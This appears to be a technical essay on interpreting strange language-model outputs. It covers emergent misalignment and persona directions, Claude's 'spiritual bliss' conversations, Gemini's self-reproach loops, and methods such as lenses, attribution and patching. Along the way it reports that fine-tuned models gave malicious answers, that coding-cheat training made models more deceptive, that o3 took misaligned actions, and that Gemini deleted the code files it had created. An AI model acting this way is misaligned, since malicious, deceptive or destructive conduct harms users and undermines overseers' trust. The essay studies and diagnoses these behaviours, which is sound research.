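When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became misaligned too, and its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to well-known jailbreak characters. A reward is a single number and carries almost no information about how a villain talks, so the model most plausibly learned that in pretraining.

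The effect was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1%, and training it on as many examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But after further training of each kind, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad change of character could therefore largely disappear while more of the habit of writing insecure code remained, which is hard to explain if the two were the same change.

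### Villains on the web, or personas that blur

Other groups have since found similar directions in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features made normal models give malicious answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

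*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned version of the model existed. This addresses the objection that a direction extracted from a misaligned model may only describe what training did to it. The paper also compared interventions on the persona directions with interventions on the same number of random directions, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change what a model writes.

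*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than moving it to a different character. If so, the assistant would give malicious answers because its character had blurred into others, and the model should also become worse at playing other characters. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while training it to keep giving its original questionnaire answers in other roles. If the assistant still turned malicious, that would show that its character can shift without the model losing its ability to keep characters apart.

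The misaligned models also vary more than they would if they were all playing a single villain. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more often about control and invasions of privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more bad advice. Several of their ten features concerned sarcasm and satire. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning damages answers to some questions more than others, and that a model's hidden states before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will be affected. Either a mixture of several characters or a blurred assistant could produce this pattern.

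### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case of a chat model changing its manner without being asked didn't involve harmful training. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them little instruction beyond saying they were free to do as they liked. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis and messages that contained only a stage direction for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't trained the model to behave this way.

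The company counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns:

| Word or emoji | Share of conversations | Average uses | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| dance | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| eternal | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

An average of 15 spirals over 200 conversations makes 3,000 in total, so the one conversation with 2,725 spirals produced about 91% of them. Ordinary repetition must have taken over in at least that conversation, because a character would not need that many spirals to make itself understood. The words, by contrast, appeared in nearly every conversation.

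A change of role would explain why these habits appear together. Gratitude, Sanskrit, talk of oneness and a taste for silence are unrelated as strings of tokens, but one kind of spiritual writer has them all. Lu and colleagues found that philosophical talk about AI moved models away from the assistant character, and that some models became mystical when steered far in that direction. These results make a change of role plausible, but they come from other models, and the mystical speech required strong steering. The evidence for Claude is a set of transcripts. Much of the warmth and gratitude also looks like an exaggerated version of the assistant's usual manner, which we wouldn't expect if the model had switched to a different character.

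Mutual copying explains the escalation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites the suggestion that each copy of the model reflects a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. If every message added half a nat to the log-odds of spiritual language, 28 messages would add 14 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million style more likely than not. But copying alone doesn't explain why the language becomes spiritual. It would amplify whatever came up early, so some conversations should have ended in equally intense language about other subjects, such as gardening.

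A model's training seems to determine the direction in which its conversations move. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other for up to 20 turns on controversial topics. From the same opening, each model's conversations moved towards a style and content characteristic of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When different models were paired, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners moved towards its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners' style and content.

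Later versions of Claude also differed in the topics they discussed most. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports that consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, while Opus 4.6 mostly discussed whether the exchange was a performance, and Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself. Copying was possible in all of these tests, so it can't explain the difference.

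Other companies' models show this tendency too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached a spiritual or purely symbolic phase before the halfway point. Four different companies trained these models, so the common cause may be shared training text or similar ways of training an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that assigned the phases.

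A model doesn't always need a partner with the same habits to talk this way. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models, prompted individually for sustained self-reference, claimed experiences in similar terms. This reproduces the talk of consciousness, but not the emojis or the silence. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude was given specific tasks or harmful roles and talked with an auditor, yet about 13% of the conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. One began with a plan for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist terms. The role clearly changed in that conversation, and the auditor probably wasn't trying to cause the change.

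In Anthropic's most useful comparison, the two copies could end the conversation. They typically did so after about seven turns, once they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and in most cases before they reached the emojis and the silence. The final stage therefore seems to depend largely on having to reply after the conversation is over. Kwon and Zou's models may have got stuck in polite closings for the same reason. Trained tendencies and feedback between the copies explain most of what the transcripts contain. The middle of these conversations can fairly be called a change of role, but no one has tested any prediction this description adds in Claude's hidden states.

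### What a direction leaves open

If adding a direction produces strange text, then the direction can cause such text, but the original text may have had a different cause. For example, pushing Llama towards mysticism would make it write about eternity, but so would a prompt full of poems about eternity, or a memorised hymn. Subtracting a direction from a model that is already misbehaving, as Wang and colleagues did, comes closer to showing what caused the behaviour. Even then, pushing the model hard towards the assistant character might suppress misbehaviour that had a different cause.

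Projections also have a weakness. Researchers usually average them over the tokens of a response, and each hidden state reflects the tokens already written, so a passage that turns mystical for any reason will have mystical-looking hidden states. A projection is evidence of a change of role only if it shifts before the language does.

The directions also don't correspond neatly to single traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.6, and steering towards nervousness increased carelessness by 18% as much as it increased nervousness. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed such overlaps completely, steering became much less effective, so the shared part had contributed to the steering effect. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona directions with the individual features of a network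 similar to a sparse autoencoder. The best match had a cosine of 0.38, which accounts for only 14% of the direction's squared length. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten best matches for both evil and hallucination, so a high "evil" score may partly reflect melodramatic writing.

Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that a model lacks it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that the standard method couldn't extract from a model, but that the researchers recovered by taking it from a related fine-tuned model.

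Some misbehaviour involves no obvious change of character. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on coding problems, the models became more deceptive but gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, although the toxic persona feature was somewhat more active. OpenAI found no misaligned persona in the part of o3's reinforcement learning that it examined, even where o3 took misaligned actions. That search relied on what o3 wrote, so it could have missed a change visible only in the hidden states.

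## Testing an explanation on a single strange output

Suppose a chatbot writes "lantern" in the middle of an explanation of income tax, and recomputing the log-probabilities shows that the model gave the word a probability of 50%. In most explanations of tax, the word would have a probability of about one in a million, so something added about 13.8 nats to its log-odds. The cause could be an earlier "lantern" in the context, a change of persona, or an overlap between output vectors. The text looks the same in each case. Researchers who have the weights can look for the source inside the network, but every method they could use can identify the wrong one.

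### Reading a middle layer

The logit lens, with which Vogel followed the seahorse answer, takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and gives a probability for every token. Two other methods differ from it mainly in the matrix $M_\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ contains all the output vectors, and "norm" rescales the hidden state as the model does just before its output layer. For the logit lens, $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which works if the middle layer uses the same directions for the same words as the last layer does. This is mostly true of late layers, but early layers often use different directions, which makes their readouts hard to interpret. If "lantern" first appears in the readout at layer 40, that layer may have added it, or an earlier layer may have added it in a form that the logit lens can't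 decode.

The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. Researchers fit a matrix for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. But the fit relies on correlation, so if hidden states about ghost stories usually lead to "lantern", the tuned lens can read "lantern" from a state that contains only the ghost story. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final output instead of that step.

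Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures effects instead:

$$M_\ell = J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how much the final hidden state at position $t'$ changes when the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts and over every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The readout therefore lists words that the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

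When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the top word in the J-lens readout in the middle of "crookedly" was "orange" over a range of layers. The readout switched to the next piece of "crookedly" only in the last few layers. The J-lens can thus find things that the output doesn't show, but a word in the readout may have nothing to do with the token the model is writing.

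To test whether the readouts matter, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the readout. When they swapped the J-lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" in the hidden states, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also used another method to get a vector for each concept, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

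These results concern words that a model can report. According to Anthropic, a model that can't use this part of its hidden states still produces fluent, grammatical text and recalls simple facts. Repeating a phrase or reciting a licence may be automatic in the same way, so a word's absence from the readout doesn't rule out copying or memorisation. Each J-lens direction also belongs to a single token, so a phrase of several tokens may not show up at all. The method looks more useful for detecting a change of role, because "fictional" appeared in the readout when the model was playing a character other than Claude.

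### Splitting a logit into parts

A lens can show roughly where a token becomes likely but not which part of the network made it so. Direct logit attribution answers that question for one token at one position. Every attention head and MLP layer adds a vector $c_i$ to the hidden state, and the final hidden state is the sum of these vectors divided by a normalising factor $\sigma$. The logit is therefore a sum too:

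$$z_v = u_v \cdot h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i u_v \cdot c_i$$

Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so breaking down the logit difference between the strange token $v$ and its strongest ordinary rival $r$ is more informative than breaking down the logit of $v$ alone. This means using $u_v - u_r$ in place of $u_v$.

The sum is exact but can still be a poor explanation. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* rewrites a model's whole calculation for a given input as a linear system that reproduces the result with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. A different input needs a different system, so even this doesn't show what the model would have produced in a different context.

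Attribution also measures only a component's direct effect on the output. In a pair of attention heads that copies text, the earlier head affects the output through the later one, so it may get a score near zero even though the copying would fail without it.

A sparse autoencoder gives smaller parts by approximating the hidden state as a constant plus a sum of features $f_j d_j$, where $f_j$ is a feature's strength and $d_j$ its direction. At the last layer, feature $j$ contributes $f_j\,u_v \cdot d_j/\sigma$ to the logit. The approximation leaves a remainder, which may be large for strange text if the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text. The features' names are also guesses, made by researchers or other models from the passages where each feature is active.

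An attribution graph connects such features across layers and positions, with an arrow for each direct effect, so researchers can trace an output token back to words in the prompt. They usually build one by replacing the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute and holding the attention patterns fixed. The graph may describe the substitute better than it describes the model. Holding attention fixed is a particular problem for repetition, where the main thing to explain is why the heads attend to the earlier copies.

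Activation patching tests a suspected cause by changing it. Researchers run the model on two contexts, save a component's output from one run, insert it at the same place in the other run, and measure how far the token's log-odds move. The later layers then run on the changed output, so the result includes indirect effects that attribution misses. The two contexts should differ as little as possible, or the patch will also carry over unrelated differences.

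### Accounting for 13.8 nats

A made-up example shows how attribution and patching fit together. Suppose the user of the tax chatbot had earlier pasted in a shopping list containing "lantern". For comparison, researchers change that one word to "candle" and run the model again. In the original context, "lantern" and "the" each have a probability of one half at the strange position. In the comparison context, "the" has nearly all the probability and "lantern" has one in a million. The log-odds of "lantern" therefore equal the difference between the two logits, which attribution splits as follows:

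| Component | Comparison context | Original context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head A | 0.1 | 7.1 | +7.0 |
| Attention head B | 0.0 | 2.1 | +2.1 |
| All other heads | −2.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| MLP layers after heads A and B | −3.5 | −0.4 | +3.1 |
| MLP layers before them | −5.0 | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| Input vector of the current token | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | −13.8 | 0.0 | +13.8 |

Head A accounts for about half of the increase, so the researchers patch it first. They rerun the model on the original context but give head A the output it had in the comparison context. If nothing else changed, the log-odds would fall by 7.0 nats and the probability of "lantern" would drop from 50% to 0.09%.

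Suppose they measure a drop of only 4.6 nats, which leaves the probability at 1%. When they run the attribution again, head B's contribution has risen from 2.1 to 4.5. Head B is a backup that copies the word more strongly when head A doesn't. Patching both heads lowers the log-odds by 11.0 nats, which brings the probability down to about one in 60,000. The two heads' contributions account for 9.1 of those nats, and later MLP layers that had been using the heads' output account for the other 1.9. The 2.8 nats that remain after patching both heads reach the output by some other route.

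So head A contributes 7.0 nats by attribution and 4.6 by patching. Both figures are correct. Attribution measures the head's contribution in the original run, while patching measures the effect of changing the head when the rest of the model can compensate. Someone who patched only head A would have concluded that copying supplied a third of the increase, when it supplied about four fifths.

The example also shows why nats are a better measure than probabilities. If the researchers insert head A's original output into the comparison context and this adds the full 7.0 nats, the probability of "lantern" rises from one in a million to about one in 900. The model would still almost always write "the", and the change would be barely visible on a chart of probabilities.

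All of these figures depend on which text the researchers used for comparison. With "candle" in the shopping list, the 13.8 nats measure the effect of one earlier word. If the researchers had compared the conversation with a different explanation of tax, some of the difference would have come from the topic, length and style of the text, and other components might have ranked highest in the table.

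### When the intervention moves the probability by itself

An intervention can also change a token's probability for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. Suppose that adding a direction to the hidden states only flattens the model's predictions, as doubling the temperature would. In the comparison context, the log-odds of "lantern" would then rise from −13.8 to −6.9, and its probability would rise to about one in a thousand. A researcher who looked only at "lantern" might attribute the 6.9-nat increase to the suspected cause. Checking other unlikely words would reveal the mistake, because their probabilities would all have risen too. Trying random directions of the same length also helps.

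Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, show that models can react to the disturbance itself. They disturbed eight open models while each processed one of two sentences. They did this by adding random noise to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers or by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model could identify the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most could do so perfectly.

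Stronger disturbances made the models fail at very easy questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. The amount of noise a model could tolerate varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B started to make such mistakes when the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.010, while Qwen3-32B didn't detect noise of 0.10 and tolerated up to 0.22. A steering strength that was safe for the model in one paper may therefore make another model fail.

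Setting an attention head's output to zero, as some experiments do, is risky because the rest of the network may never have received such an input. Patching in the head's output from a similar context is less disruptive. But the combination of that output with the rest of the run may still be new to the model, so the patch itself could cause an unexpected result.

### Looking for the cause in training

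Even a perfect account of the calculation leaves open how the model came to calculate in this way. One approach is to compare it with an earlier version of itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs a model from before fine-tuning and one from after it on the same ordinary web text, then averages the difference between their hidden states:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

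The average covers 10,000 texts and is computed separately for each of the first five positions $j$ in a middle layer. Researchers can read $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the logit lens, or add it to the hidden states and see what the model writes. They can also use a Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt for repeating a token. The model then outputs the token that the vector most resembles.

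On 33 test models, these readouts revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. One was a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its readout included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", none of which appeared in the lists. An AI agent that received the readouts was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

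The traces are probably this clear because the models overfitted to a single subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them. A company's full post-training covers a huge range of subjects, so failing to find a strange word in the difference would be weak evidence that post-training didn't contribute to it. For one known output, scoring the same text with both versions of the model is simpler. If the log-odds of the strange word are −13.8 in the earlier version and 0 in the later one, the training in between caused the whole increase. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of rewards and example responses.

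If the training data are available, researchers can also search them for the output. OLMoTrace does this for the open OLMo models, searching trillions of tokens and returning documents that contain the same words. The main danger is reading too much into a match, since some matches are coincidences. In a collection with ten trillion positions, a phrase with a surprisal of 20 nats should turn up about 20,000 times by chance, whereas a random 32-digit hexadecimal string, at 88.7 nats, should never do so. An exact search also misses paraphrases, so finding no match doesn't rule out that the model learned the idea from its data.

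Sometimes it is more useful to estimate how often ordinary inputs would make the strange token the model's first choice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two ways to do this for tokens too rare to appear in random samples. One is importance sampling, the kind of distorted sampling that Dorman and colleagues used on children's stories. It depends on finding inputs that lead to the token, so it could miss a backdoor if the search never found the trigger phrase.

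Activation extrapolation doesn't need an input that makes the model produce the token. In its main version, researchers collect the final hidden states from 65,536 random inputs and split each one into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder. They then combine every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial hidden states, and count how many would give the token the highest probability. This assumes that the part and the remainder vary independently. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. But the models had at most four layers, and the tokens in every input were drawn independently, so neither method is ready for estimating how often a chatbot will produce strange text.

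### Seven explanations and their cheapest tests

Most investigations can begin with much simpler tests, listed here in rough order of cost:

| Explanation | Cheapest test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail sampling | Score the text with the original weights on trusted software | The strange token had a high probability |
| Serving fault | Compare these scores with the ones the server recorded | The two sets of scores agree |
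| Output geometry | In the same scores, look up the tokens with the most similar output vectors | The strange token rose but its neighbours did not |
| Copying | Replace earlier copies of the word or phrase and score again | The log-odds hardly fall, or there were no earlier copies |
| Reward | Score the text with a version saved before reinforcement learning | The strange token was already as likely |
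| Role shift | Write down the character's other habits, then score examples of them in the same context | They are no more likely than in an ordinary context |
| Memorisation | Search the training data | The string and its close variants are absent |

One pass through the model provides the scores for the top three rows. Testing for copying requires a second pass, and testing for a reward requires another version of the model. Testing for role shift requires a set of examples that someone writes before looking at the results. Searching the training data is easy once an index exists, but building an index of trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing resources.

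Researchers should test the first strange token separately from the later ones. More than one explanation may also remain after testing. For example, a reward can favour a character, and the model can then repeat that character's favourite phrase by copying it. Patching and steering can show how much each cause contributes to a particular output. Retraining the model without the suspected reward or data is the most expensive test and usually the most convincing.

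Outsiders can run very few of these tests on a closed model. They lack the training data, the earlier checkpoints, the full list of logits, and the hidden states needed for lenses, attribution and patching. They can still edit the context, send the same prompt many times and count the results.

With an open model, researchers can run any test that needs only the weights, and some of these tests are now easy. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made J-lenses for eight models, and Neuronpedia lets visitors try one on a Qwen model. But most developers of open models don't release the training data or the checkpoints from reinforcement learning.

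### Gemini's loops of self-reproach

In June 2025, users of Google's chatbot Gemini began posting replies in which it berated itself for failing at a task. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* describes a conversation in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer reported another in which Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet and the universe, and finally to everything and to nothing, before writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

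The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates such reports from June to early August. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was not having that bad a day. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it. A user quoted in TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* instead wrote that Gemini was torturing itself and that this raised concerns about AI welfare.

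Tail sampling is easy to rule out for the loop. Even if each "I am a disgrace" had a 50% chance of leading to another, 85 more in a row would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-26}$. Output geometry is also unlikely, because the replies consist of ordinary words that fit the conversation, and there was no missing token to replace. Memorisation is harder to judge without Google's data. Finding a copy of one sentence there would prove little, since people have often called themselves a disgrace.

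Kilpatrick didn't say whether the bug was in the servers or in the model. The best evidence against a server fault comes from Gemma, Google's family of open models, which anyone can run on their own software. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models impossible number puzzles and other tasks, and rejected every answer. A language model then rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. With seven rejections in a row, over 70% of the conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached a rating of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for each model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiraled into self-criticism but stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes ended in capital letters and rows of sad faces.

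To test whether post-training was responsible, the researchers cut short 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, reworded them, and had the base and chat versions of three models continue them. When they cut a reply to a number puzzle after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, 6% of the continuations from Gemma's chat version were highly frustrated, compared with 2% from its base version and none from the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's post-training had therefore raised the log-odds of a highly frustrated continuation by about 1.1 nats, whereas the other developers' training had reduced the tendency. A reward could be the cause, but post-training also includes example responses, and nobody outside Google can test the stages separately.

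If a model is playing a distressed character, it should show distress in ways other than repeating a phrase. Gemini's resignations and the deleted files fit this prediction, and copying doesn't explain them. Soligo and colleagues also looked for signs of emotion inside Gemma's network. They sorted about 1,200 vocabulary tokens into six emotions, then used the logit lens to compare those tokens' scores with their usual values. In 12 frustrated conversations, the scores for negative emotions were already high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words.

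A change of role should produce this order, but the result has another explanation. The conversation already contained the user's rejections, and hidden states that predict an apology or complaint a few words later would raise the same scores.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses, on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions that weren't puzzles. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well, but training only the layers from 40 onwards did not. Training those later layers could have corrected a preference for certain words, so the cause seems to be something in earlier layers that many frustrated replies share.

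The calmer Gemma hardly ever started despairing on its own, but when the researchers started it off with a reworded version of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated too. The rewording makes it less likely that exact copying was the only cause, although some repeated phrases may have remained.

None of these experiments examined Gemini's internals, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether even Gemma's replies reflect internal states, role-play or learned patterns in how people express frustration. The most plausible reading combines the two public explanations, in which Gemini took on the role of a despairing programmer and then got stuck copying one line. Google could test this with a few passes through the model, after replacing most of the "I am a disgrace" lines with other expressions of despair. If copying sustained the loop, the log-odds of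 that sentence should fall sharply. If Gemini had also taken on the role, other despairing sentences should remain much more likely than in an ordinary coding session.

### Asking the model

Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reported that users who asked Gemini about the problem got the answer that it had no feelings and the problem was just a bug. This answer is weak evidence against the distressed-character explanation, just as the earlier complaints are weak evidence for real distress. In a new conversation, the model has no access to the hidden states behind the old reply. It can only produce a likely answer to the question, and developers often train chatbots in how to answer questions about their feelings.

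If someone asks the model to explain a strange output in the same conversation, attention gives the model some access to its earlier hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude whether it could detect an implanted thought, and inserted the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while Claude processed the message. Claude named the word in most trials. When they inserted only the part of a concept that lay outside the J-lens directions, Claude could rarely name the concept, even when the insertion was much stronger. A model may therefore be able to report a concept it was using, but not which attention heads copied a word.

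Fornasiere and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether models recognise implanted concepts or the added direction simply pushes them towards related words. Their own experiments avoid this problem by using random noise, which has no meaning. Even so, the models' answers were an unreliable guide to what they could detect. OLMo 3.1 32B was good at choosing which of two sentences had been disturbed, but it rarely answered "Yes" when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to preference training, which had made the model more reluctant to say yes when uncertain but no less sensitive to the noise.
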